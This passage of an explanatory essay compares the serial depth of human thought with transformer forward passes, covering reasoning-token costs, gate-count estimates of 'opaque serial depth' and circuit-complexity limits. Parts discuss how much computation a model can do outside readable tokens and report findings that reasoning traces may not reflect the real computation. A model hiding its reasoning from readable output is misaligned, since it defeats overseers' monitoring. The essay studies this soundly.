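Rotation doesn't require a long series of steps either. Once a graphics program knows the angle, it turns an object through 180 degrees with the same few multiplications per point as through 20. Shepard and Metzler found that telling people the axis and direction in advance saved them at most 20% of their time, so most of the time probably went on the rotation itself. People seem to pass through the angles in between, although they may well turn all the parts of the object together, which would make the process both wide and deep. It may not consist of separate steps. The Stanford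 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these findings suggested an important role for analog representations in thinking, which fit poorly with the view of the mind as a digital computer.

Of the three tasks, tracing a curve is most like following the ball under the cups, because where the curve goes next depends on where it is now. But a system could also trace it by merging, which means finding the two ends of every short piece at the same time and then joining neighbouring pieces in pairs. The brain may do something like this. Roelfsema's group found that tracing is faster where the curves are far apart. Their explanation is that neurons in higher areas respond to larger parts of the picture, so they can cover a longer piece of curve in one step. When the curves are close together, only neurons that respond to small parts of the picture can tell them apart.

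So the straight lines are good evidence that people often work in sequence, or divide a fixed capacity in a way that looks sequential, but poor evidence that the tasks require working in sequence.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Neuron, 2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated how many bits of information per second people's deliberate actions carry. A skilled typist hits about ten keys per second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which makes about 10 bits per second. Someone who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded has to take in which of about 4 × 10¹⁹ arrangements it is in, or about 65 bits. One of the fastest solvers did so in about five and a half seconds, or about 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister got similar figures for other skills. They estimate that the senses, by contrast, gather about a billion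 bits per second.

They also argue that the part of the brain that controls behaviour handles one thing at a time. When two tasks each need a decision, for example, people delay the second decision until they have made the first. They suggest that this goes back to the earliest nervous systems, which mainly steered an animal through its surroundings. An animal can be in only one place at a time, and abstract thinking may be a kind of movement through a space of ideas.

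The estimate limits a person's output, not the depth of their thinking. A chess player who thinks for a minute and then picks one of 32 possible moves has produced 5 bits, or a twelfth of a bit per second, whether they spent the minute on a long chain of reasoning or on daydreaming. A system that does many steps before each action would have a low rate, but so would one that is simply slow.

### How far people look ahead

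Planning is the kind of thinking that matters most for the argument about search. Bas van Opheusden, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues used a board game to measure how far ahead people plan in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows by nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is much simpler than chess, so it is practical to fit a model to people's moves, but good players still have reason to think several moves ahead.

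Their model searches from the current position. It scores each possible move by features such as three pieces in a row, and looks further into the most promising line first, dropping lines that score badly. It sometimes overlooks features, as people do. The researchers fitted the model to each player's choices and checked it against data not used in the fitting, including how long people took to move and where they looked. According to the fitted model, people planned further ahead as they became more expert, both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games played on a mobile app. Better players also remembered positions more accurately.

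The researchers in such a study infer planning depth from the version of the model that best predicts a player's moves, and a different model might produce different numbers. Depth also has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, since it counts moves ahead and the brain may take many steps to imagine each move. Still, players took longer in positions where the model searched more, which makes it hard to believe that they simply recognise the right move.

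In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024), Kristopher Jensen, Guillaume Hennequin and Marcelo Mattar built a recurrent neural network that could choose between thinking and moving. The network learned by trial and error to find a goal in a maze and return to it as often as possible before time ran out. At any point it could take a step, or it could stop and simulate a series of moves, which it chose in the same way as its real ones. Simulating took time that the network could have spent moving, but the result came back as a new input and could change what the network did next.

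The network learned to simulate when it was worth the delay. For example, it paused more when it was far from the goal, as did people who played the same game. Its simulations also resembled replay in rats. During replay, neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, briefly fire in the order they would if the rat were running along a path.

This is perhaps the clearest account of how a brain might turn recurrence into search, but the researchers built in the ability to simulate, and the network only had to learn when to use it. The loop through the simulation also differs from the loops between cortical areas. The network produces an imagined path, receives it as input and continues from there, much as a language model does with its own text.

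People use a similar loop outside their heads when they do long division on paper, talk through a difficult decision with a friend, or move chess pieces around on a spare board to study a position. The page holds intermediate results that would otherwise have to stay in memory, and the person can come back to them after an interruption. Unlike a standard transformer, people can also carry on for many steps without writing or saying anything, as in Shepard and Metzler's experiment. The steps also don't have to be in words. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, cites brain imaging that separates the language areas from a network active in mathematics and novel problem-solving, as well as evidence that people who have lost much of their language to brain damage can still reason logically.

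### Seconds and tokens

A language model's chain of thought takes the place of this silent work, so researchers can test whether it gets longer on problems that take people longer. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) did this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. Large reasoning models are language models that developers train to write a long chain of thought by rewarding them for correct answers. The researchers, whose main model was DeepSeek-R1, compared the number of tokens in its chain of thought with people's response times on seven kinds of problem. These ranged from arithmetic and logic to puzzles in which people must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and apply it to a new grid. They counted tokens rather than time because a model's running time depends mostly on its hardware, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking*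 explains.

Within each kind of problem, the model wrote more on the items that took people longer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that these correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. The average was 0.57, so one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Across the seven kinds of problem the correlation was 0.97, but that figure rests on only seven points. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the least text, and the coloured grids took the most of both. The paper also found a similar match when people and models judged difficult cases in content moderation.

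Part of the match could come from reading, since a longer question takes people longer to read and may also lead a model to write more. Arthur controlled for this in a new set of problems, where the task was to choose which of two explanations better fitted the beginning and end of a short story. Arthur chose this kind of problem because its difficulty doesn't show in its form, as it often does in logic puzzles. A model that has learned which forms of argument are hard could write more on them without doing any more reasoning.

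The study had 120 people and 160 problems. Length alone correlated at 0.67 with people's response times. After Arthur removed its effect, the seven reasoning models still correlated with people at 0.23 to 0.55. The same problems were also hard for both. People got 82.5% right on the problems that DeepSeek-R1 got right but only 47.8% on those it got wrong, slightly worse than guessing.

The comparison with an ordinary language model gives no firm evidence that training on reasoning produces the match. DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training and was only told to think step by step, reached 0.20, against 0.33 for R1, and the difference was not statistically significant. With only 160 problems, though, the study could have missed a real advantage for R1.

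### Turning the effort up and down

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises three critical letters about De Varda and colleagues' paper. Vankov and colleagues found that changing the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about "2 + 2". They concluded that trace length may reflect a learned habit of wordiness. Hu suggested that the text might be scaffolding that helps the model produce the next words but doesn't record the computation. Dujmović objected that similar behaviour doesn't imply similar workings, any more than it would for a bird and a car. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing a regularity in how both systems allocate effort and had not claimed that the two systems use the same algorithm.

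Hu and Wang then tested whether the match with people depends on the effort setting. They ran GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort on six of the original seven tasks. The correlation across tasks was 0.89 at every setting, and the correlations within tasks also varied little.

This result does little to show that the likeness is stable, because the setting barely changed how much the models wrote, and on arithmetic it made almost no difference. Hu and Wang had warned before the analysis that a stable match would be uninformative in that case. Their statistical tests for an effect of the setting were also inconclusive. They read the result as a sign that the models learn how to distribute effort during training and that the setting only caps the total. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show how well the match would hold if the models thought for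 much longer or shorter.

Their arithmetic results are more useful. People took longer on problems with more digits, more numbers to add or a carry from one column to the next, and the models almost always wrote more for them. A carry slowed people significantly only when the problem was in digits rather than words, and the larger model showed the same pattern, which would be hard to explain by wordiness alone.

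### The same costs from different machinery

If two systems both solve problems in stages, we should expect both to do more work on problems that need more stages, just as walking and cycling both take longer over longer distances. A match in the amount of work therefore tells us about the problems, and that both systems do more when more is needed, but it leaves open what happens in each step. Townsend's point about memory scanning applies even more strongly here. If a serial process and a parallel one can produce the same line in one person, then similar lines in a person and a network are weak evidence of a common design.

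The length of a chain of thought is also only a rough guide to its depth. A model that tries four unrelated approaches to a problem writes four times as much as one that tries a single approach, but it hasn't reasoned four times as deeply, because the four attempts could have run in parallel. Some of the text may not contribute to the answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* reports that models sometimes keep writing after their activations already reveal the final answer, and that stopping early could save up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. Human response times are a rough guide to depth too, because they include reading, checking and hesitating.

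Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a dispute over whether reasoning traces are meaningful or even cause the answers. The match in effort between models and people doesn't depend on how that dispute is resolved. De Varda told MIT News that the traces often contain errors and nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably happens in an abstract form, as it does in people. On this view, the number of tokens would measure how long the model worked, regardless of their content.

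Most of the matching tasks were also verbal. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) attributes differences between people and vision-language models, which take both images and text, to the models' weakness at processing images step by step. In one of its tasks, similar to Shepard and Metzler's, people decided as quickly as they could whether two letters were the same or different. Newer models may do better, but a match on word problems may not extend to the kind of thinking that psychologists timed first.

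The most important limit for the argument about search is that the number of tokens measures how many times the whole network has run. The match therefore gives no reason to expect anything like human deliberation inside a single forward pass.

### When the answer is wrong

People and models can also agree on which problems are hard but respond differently to the difficulty. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the coloured grids, people spent about 27% longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, whereas the models' chains of thought were about 26% longer on failed attempts than on successful ones. The differences went in the same direction on problems of everyday intuitive reasoning, though the human difference was not statistically significant.

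The contrast in how long people and models spend on wrong answers appears only when comparing attempts at the same problem. Across problems, harder ones take both of them longer, and both get them wrong more often. The contrast didn't fully recur in a third task, which tested reasoning about relations. When Wang analysed people and models separately in that task, successful attempts were longer for both, although each model had made only five to eight errors. The data also contained only one attempt per model on each problem, so the model figures mostly compare different models on the same puzzle.

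People's failed attempts on the grids are short on average, perhaps because some people give up early. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the grid, while the slowest quarter had a median of 79, so other people seem to work hard and still fail. When models failed, their text contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" than successful text of the same length.

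Wang attributes the difference to the benefit each system predicts from continuing. A rational system should continue as long as the expected improvement from another step justifies the resources it uses, much as Jensen's network learned to do in the maze. A person who sees no way forward has good reason to stop, because continuing takes time and effort. A model may have learned to continue for much longer, either because it predicts that another step will help or because training rewarded length itself. Wang proposes randomly assigning the same model different token budgets, many times on the same problem, and measuring whether its accuracy keeps rising with the budget.

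## How many steps in series fit in one forward pass?

A model can write a longer chain of thought when a problem is harder, but each forward pass that produces it has a fixed length. Counting layers measures that length only roughly, because a layer has no clear definition. Google's Gemma 3 models with a billion or more parameters, whose designs are public, have between 26 and 62 layers. Each layer contains two main operations and four rescalings, so someone could reasonably count it as one step, two steps or six.

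Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, avoid the question by breaking the whole network down into very simple operations and counting those.

### Counting gates

Each gate in their circuits either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or applies a simple function to a single number. Every gate counts as one step, and the depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

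Because a gate takes at most two numbers, adding up a long list takes several steps. The quickest way is to add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, much as the four people merged their tables of cup swaps. A list of n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, so a thousand numbers take 10 steps and a million take 20.

Their worked example is a tiny network that takes in one number, passes it through two hidden layers of four neurons each, and outputs one number. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and then applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

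- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the single input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs by their weights at the same time (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds them (2 steps), which makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With a thousand neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, the two sums would take 10 steps each and the depth would rise only to 25, though the network would need much more hardware.

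### From a network to a language model

A language model runs its network once for every token, so the longest path through a long answer goes through thousands of passes. But that path also goes through the tokens, which people can read. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't go through anything readable. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning still has the opaque serial depth of a single pass.

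For the smallest of the Gemma 3 models they counted, with about a billion parameters, the sum goes like this. Looking up a token's list of numbers takes 19 steps. In 22 of the 26 layers, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 169 steps. The other four attend to the whole text, up to about 32,000 tokens, and take 181 steps each. A last rescaling takes 17 steps and scoring the possible next tokens takes 12:

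19 + (22 × 169) + (4 × 181) + 17 + 12 = 4,490.

Of the 169 gate steps in an ordinary layer, 124 add up long lists of numbers. Each gate step is a piece of arithmetic, and what a person would call a step of reasoning takes many of them. In the cup puzzle, a network that followed one swap per layer would use about 170 gate steps per swap.

Longer texts add very little. Each doubling of the text adds 8 steps, because only the four layers that attend to everything have longer sums to do. The number of layers matters far more:

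| Model | Layers | Depth counted by hand | Depth from the automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

### Why the figures are upper bounds

All of these figures are upper bounds. Serial depth is defined as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network, and finding that circuit is probably intractable. Any such circuit gives an upper bound, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the depth of the natural one. Their automatic calculator does this in seconds but gives figures about 28% higher, because it takes the program as written. For example, if a program adds up a list and then adds a constant, the calculator counts an extra step, even though the constant could have been included in the list.

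The hand counts aren't tight either. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, recounted the same 1B model in September 2026 and got 1,954 steps, less than half of DeepMind's figure. An ordinary layer fell from 169 steps to 73. Some of the saving came from running the rescaling alongside other work. The rest came from more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. Gemma's internal numbers are only 16 bits, so two of them fit into each input and the first round of a sum can add four numbers at once. The two groups therefore count in slightly different units, and their figures shouldn't go into one ranking.

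In the paper that followed, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rule of thumb for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers the model keeps for each token, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, the rule gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, very close to the detailed count.

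By their measure, no open model that reasons in a written chain of thought has a serial depth above 17,000. Companies with closed models don't publish the details needed for a count, but Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any of those models had more than twice that depth. The best public clue is a remark by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of the company's frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

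Depth has also grown slowly. In the open models that Redwood Research looked at, depth rose roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active in a pass. If the computing power used for training keeps growing fivefold a year, that trend would double depth only every three to four years. Developers have given models more serial steps mainly by letting them generate more tokens.

### What the number leaves out

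More serial steps don't always allow more reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model from China, is an outlier because every layer runs a rescaling procedure that repeats many times in series, adding up to 12,200 steps over its 61 layers. But each run of the procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't be doing any reasoning. Redwood Research treats this as a flaw in its own definition. Excluding such small computations would fix it, but someone would have to judge which ones are small enough.

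The figure can also depend heavily on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma starts from a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing one token after another. Each revision passes to the next a draft in tokens plus a list of numbers for every position. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepMind's calculator to bound the model's serial depth. The depth is at most 608,016 if the lists of numbers are unreadable, because all 48 revisions then form one opaque chain, and at most 23,571 if they are readable. The lower bound is not much more than the 21,235 for the ordinary Gemma 4 model with the same underlying network.

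Engels and colleagues argue for the lower figure. They replaced each list with one built from only the few most likely tokens at that position, and the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Redwood Research still classes DiffusionGemma as having high opaque depth, and expects this kind of after-the-fact reading to work less well as models grow. Both positions are reasonable, because the experiment tested one trained model, while Redwood wants a rule that companies can apply before training a model.

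There is much less to argue about with an ordinary transformer, because its tokens are words and information from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only through them.

### A brain on the same scale

The following comparison of a forward pass with a stretch of human thinking is a back-of-envelope illustration, not a published result. It uses the earlier estimate that a neuron takes about five milliseconds to respond, so about a hundred neural steps fit in half a second. If each step took ten milliseconds, all the times below would double.

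One way to compare a transformer with a brain is to count each layer as one neuron responding to its inputs. The 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B then correspond to 62 neurons firing one after another, which takes about 0.3 seconds. The 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B correspond to 0.13 seconds, slightly less than the 0.15 seconds in which people's brains can tell whether a photograph contains an animal.

The other way is to count the steps in series inside each neuron, using DeepMind's rules. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs, a number modellers use in work that *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes. The neuron multiplies each input by the strength of its connection (1 step), adds the 10,000 products (14 steps) and compares the total with a threshold (1 step). That makes 16 steps per firing. Tripling the inputs to 30,000 would add one more. Half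 a second of firing in series then comes to about 1,600 steps. The 11,662 steps of Gemma 3 27B would take a chain of neurons 3.6 seconds, and the 4,490 steps of the 1B model would take 1.4 seconds.

So the second method gives a time more than ten times longer than the first, because a transformer layer does far more in series than one neuron does under these rules. The layer compares tokens, mixes information between them, transforms the result and rescales at several points, and each of these operations involves at least one long sum. One layer has about the same serial depth as eleven simple neurons in a row.

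Both methods treat a neuron as a device that adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough. But a cortical neuron receives most of its inputs on dendrites, branches that can process signals locally before passing them on. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that predicting the output of one pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex, takes an artificial network of at least two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body.

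Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, arrived at a much larger number. They trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed computer simulation of a rat pyramidal neuron responds to streams of input. Fully connected networks failed at every size they tried. A network that applies the same filters along the recent history of the inputs succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each, and explained 94.6% of the variance in the cell body's voltage. The 2021 version in the journal *Neuron*, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, gives a range of five to eight layers.

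Two controls suggest that this depth comes from interactions between inputs. An artificial network with a single hidden unit could reproduce the behavior of a textbook model neuron, which only adds up its inputs and leaks charge over time. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the simulated rat cell, a single hidden layer was enough. The current through an NMDA receptor depends on the voltage around it, so inputs that arrive close together on a branch change each other's effect. Without these interactions, the neuron is much closer to the textbook model.

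If each firing is worth five to eight layers, the comparison swings the other way. This table gives the time a brain would need for as many steps in series as one forward pass contains:

| What one neuron's firing is worth | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.13 seconds | 0.31 seconds |
| 16 gate steps | 1.4 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| Five to eight layers | 0.02 to 0.03 seconds | 0.04 to 0.06 seconds |

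The last row is probably too favourable to the brain. The layers of the network that imitates a neuron are much simpler than a transformer's, so they shouldn't count one for one. Also, the current through NMDA receptors builds up over tens of milliseconds, so a neuron may not be able to use its full depth in a five-millisecond step. If the full computation took 25 milliseconds, the last row would be about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for the larger model, close to the estimate from simple layer counting.

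The number of layers may also depend as much on the design of the imitating network as on the neuron. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a compact model with an internal memory that carries over from one moment to the next. It matched the output of a detailed simulation of the same type of cell using a few thousand parameters, while the earlier networks needed millions. As in the research on vision, recurrence took the place of stacked layers.

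The estimates for the larger model run from 0.04 to 3.6 seconds, about a ninetyfold range, so whether transformers are deeper or shallower than brains depends on how one counts. But the whole range is well below the time people spend on a hard problem. Even the 17,000 steps of the deepest open models come to about six seconds of neurons firing in series, if a simple neuron takes about 14 steps under Redwood's gate rules. One forward pass therefore has about the serial depth of a glance or a few seconds of human thought. To fit in one pass, a search like a person's ten minutes over a chess position would have to be far more parallel or far shorter.

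### Up and to the right

It is hard to use even this many steps, because information can move only in certain directions. If the words of a text are laid out from left to right, with the layers stacked above each word, information can move up the stack above its own word, and attention can carry it right to later words, one layer higher each time, but it can never move down.

If the network computes a result at layer 20 of 26 while reading one word, it can use that result at later words only from layer 21 onward, which leaves six layers for anything that builds on it.

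Mozer and colleagues argue that this is what goes wrong with the fisherman who drives to the bank. The example rests on an experiment that Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun reported in 2025, using Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They copied the network's internal activity for a word into another run of the model, which then put that activity into words. In the lower layers, the activity for "bank" mixed the two meanings. Deep in the network, it represented the riverbank meaning.

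Suppose the meaning of "bank" settles at layer 6, as in Mozer and colleagues' diagram. Layers 1 to 5 can then match the cash machine in the later question only with the ambiguous "bank", so the network can have mostly formed the answer "yes" before the riverbank meaning is available. The error happened after just two dependent inferences, so the network had plenty of layers left, but the result it needed would have appeared too late for the earlier layers to use.

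A second example from the same paper is weaker evidence about depth. A user asked the fast version of Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100, then guessed 60, 41 and 70. The replies were "lower", "lower" and "higher", which no number satisfies. But the earlier guesses and replies were in the text, and checking a new reply against them takes few steps in series. The version of Gemini 3 that writes out its thoughts chose 42 but still answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. Its written reasoning was part of the input, so a result available only in the upper layers can't explain the mistake, and models must also sometimes fail to use information they can easily access.

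Many changing situations also don't push the state into higher layers. A transformer can look back over the whole text, so it can often track a situation by finding the right earlier word, as Mozer and colleagues accept. If a story says that Anna went to the kitchen, then the garden, then the attic, the network needs only the last place mentioned. It can also split the state into parts and update them separately. If Anna and Ben each make ten moves, and each move depends on that person's previous position, the longest chain has ten steps, not twenty. The number of layers becomes a serious constraint when each change depends on the whole previous state, as when the rule for the next swap of the cups depends on their current arrangement.

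## What can a network of fixed depth not compute?

Gate counts measure how long a forward pass is, but they don't show which problems need a longer one. Theorists study this by fixing the number of layers, letting the input grow, and working out which problems the network can still solve. They use circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the size and depth of the circuits that solve them.

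### Four classes of problem

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose inputs vary in length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) gives the standard definitions of three classes of problem, and P is a fourth. In all four, the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

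| Class | Gates | Depth | Example of a problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Constant | Is at least one of n switches on? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Constant | Are more than half of the switches on? |
| NC1 | AND and OR with two inputs each, and NOT | Proportional to log n | Is a long logical expression true? |
| P | Any of these | Any | What does this circuit output? |

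Constant depth means that the circuit for a million inputs is no deeper than the circuit for ten. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. With majority gates, circuits of constant depth can count, add up long lists of numbers, multiply, divide and sort. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

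A gate in AC0 or TC0 can take a million inputs and still count as one step, whereas the gate counts for Google's Gemma models allowed only two inputs per gate.

Each class in the table contains the ones above it, but theorists have proved little about which classes are strictly larger. They proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits can't compute majority, so AC0 is smaller than TC0. It is still open whether TC0 equals P, as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, though hardly any theorist believes that constant depth is enough for everything a computer can do in reasonable time.

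### Why a forward pass fits in TC0

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a constant number of layers can compute only functions in TC0 if its numbers have about log n bits each, where n is the number of input tokens. That precision is a natural choice because numbering n tokens takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a million tokens. In 2025, David Chiang strengthened the result by showing that a very simple procedure can write out the corresponding TC0 circuits for every input length.

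The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Two numbers of log₂ n bits have only n² possible combinations of values. A circuit can therefore multiply them by looking up the answer in a table with n² rows, using an AND gate to recognise each row and an OR gate to collect the result. The same trick works for any function of a few such numbers.
2. To score how well each token matches each other token, the circuit needs a copy of this machinery for each of the n² pairs. The copies all run at the same time, so they add gates but no depth.
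3. Each token then needs a weighted sum over up to n tokens, which is where majority gates come in. A number of log₂ n bits is at most about n, so a table can turn it into that many 1s on separate wires. Adding up n numbers then means counting the 1s on about n² wires. For every k, one gate tests whether at least k of them are on.
4. The second half of the layer transforms each token's list of numbers separately, which takes more tables and more sums.

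If one layer takes c serial steps, a network with L layers takes c × L steps, regardless of the text's length.

Widening a fixed-depth transformer means using a longer list of numbers for each token. Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu and others showed in 2024 that if the length of this list can grow as a fixed power of n, these transformers can compute everything in TC0, but still nothing outside it.

Precision matters more. Suppose every number has eight bits, however long the text is. A token that attends equally to n others should give each a weight of 1/n, which eight bits can't represent accurately when the text is long enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with constant precision are limited to AC0, even if their width grows, so they can no longer compute whether more than half the words in a long text are "yes". Transformers whose attention copies from a single best-matching token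 also stay within AC0, however precise their numbers are. Unlimited precision would make transformers much more powerful, but no hardware could store such numbers.

Real models often use 16-bit numbers however long the text is, so strictly speaking their precision is constant. But 16 bits are enough to give about 65,000 tokens distinct numbers, so for texts of ordinary length, the version of the theorem with log n bits probably describes these models better.

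### Turning logic into shuffles

The five-cup puzzle can be extended from eight swaps to n. Merging the swaps in pairs takes log₂ n rounds, and each round combines five-row tables using only a few two-input gates per table. So tracking the cups is in NC1.

In 1989 David Barrington proved that every problem in NC1 can be translated into a list of shuffles of five objects. A constant-depth network that could track the objects through any such list could therefore solve every problem in NC1.

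The proof turns logic into shuffles. Suppose A and B are two facts in the input, each true or false, and the question is whether both are true. Take two ways of shuffling the cups. The "shift" moves every cup one place to the right, and the cup in place 5 goes round to place 1. The "scramble" moves the cup in place 1 to place 3, the one in 3 to 5, the one in 5 to 4, the one in 4 to 2 and the one in 2 to 1. Now write these instructions:

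1. If A is true, do the shift.
2. If B is true, do the scramble.
3. If A is true, undo the shift.
4. If B is true, undo the scramble.

If A is false, only the scramble and its reversal remain, so every cup ends where it started. If B is false, the shift and its reversal cancel in the same way. If both are true, the shuffles don't cancel, and a ball that starts in place 1 goes to place 2, back to 1, round to 5 and then to 3. So the ball ends in place 3 if both are true, and in place 1 otherwise.

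When both facts are true, the four instructions together move the cups in a cycle through all five places. So, once the places are renumbered, this combined shuffle can replace the shift or the scramble in a longer list that tests a more complicated condition. NOT needs only an extra shuffle at the end, and NOT and AND together can express OR.

Each extra level of AND makes the list four times as long, so a circuit with log₂ n levels gives a list of about 4^(log₂ n) = n² shuffles. Writing the list takes almost no depth, because each line depends on only one fact in the input. Once the facts are known, each shuffle can be replaced by four swaps, which gives an ordinary list of swaps.

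Following five cups is therefore "complete" for NC1, meaning it belongs to the class and is as hard as any other problem in it. A transformer with a constant number of layers can follow lists of every length only if TC0 and NC1 are the same class.

Barrington's theorem also implies that NC¹ contains exactly the problems that circuits of constant width and polynomial size can solve, which is the background to *Topology inside NC¹* (2026). Such a circuit can have many layers, but it passes only a fixed number of bits from each layer to the next, like a person who works through a long list of swaps while keeping one finger on the right cup. So a process that takes thousands of steps in series can be rearranged into a shallow one if it only has to remember a fixed amount at any time.

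### Why it takes five cups

With fewer cups, the puzzle is easy for a network of constant depth. If there are two cups, the ball moves with every swap, so the network only has to count the swaps and check whether the total is odd or even.

With three cups, the network only needs to count twice. If the cups sit at the corners of a triangle, every shuffle is a rotation of the triangle, possibly followed by a flip. The order of the shuffles matters only because a flip reverses the direction of later rotations. The network can first work out, for each shuffle, whether the number of earlier flips is odd or even. Then it can add up the rotations, counting those after an odd number of flips as backward, and take the remainder after dividing by three.

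Four cups need three rounds of counting. The method fails with five cups for the same reason that Barrington's trick works. The trick combines two shuffles by doing both and then undoing both in the same order. With four cups or fewer, repeatedly combining the results this way soon produces only shuffles that move no cups. With five, combining two cycles through all five places can produce another such cycle, so the process can be repeated indefinitely.

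Bingbin Liu and colleagues studied such solutions in transformers in 2023 and called them shortcuts. A shortcut replicates a step-by-step process with far fewer layers than the process has steps. They showed that a transformer with about log n layers can replicate any automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. For many automata, such as the puzzles with two, three and four cups, a constant number of layers is enough.

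### Is the question still open?

Whether TC0 and NC1 differ was still open in September 2026. *Topology inside NC¹* describes an even more basic gap in what had been proved. It concerns constant-depth circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates, plus gates that test whether the number of 1s is divisible by six. No one had ruled out that these circuits could solve every problem solvable in exponential time, an enormously larger class than NC1. TC0 circuits can do everything these circuits can, so a proof that some problem in NC1 lies outside TC0 would have ruled this out too.

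AI systems have since made progress on related questions, but apparently not on this one. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) describes a paper by OpenAI that overcame a limit that had stood for about four decades. The OpenAI paper gives an explicit function for which circuits of three alternating layers of OR and AND gates must be larger than previous methods could prove. A later paper by Chukhin extended the improvement to every fixed depth of three or more. These results concern AC0, a class of circuits too weak to count how many of their inputs are 1.

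In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow calls it the most important result in the field so far this year, but explains that it gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than logical ones.

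So the claim that a fixed-depth transformer can't follow five cups through arbitrarily long lists rests on a conjecture that nearly all theorists accept. The conjecture seems to remain unproven more because proof techniques are weak than because the answer is in doubt.

### What a little depth buys

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that letting depth grow to about log n layers is enough for two important kinds of problem. One is recognising a regular language, which means deciding whether an automaton would accept a string of symbols. Following the cups is a problem of this kind, because five cups have only 120 arrangements. The other is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of links. Many chains of reasoning have this form, such as deciding whether A implies Z given that A implies B, B implies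 C, and so on.

For regular languages, the network merges neighbouring symbols in pairs, as the four people did with the swaps. Liu and colleagues had already used this idea, but their construction needed different weights for each input length, used an unusual way of encoding positions, and left out the connections that add each layer's input to its output, which are a standard part of the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal removed these restrictions, so one set of weights works for every length.

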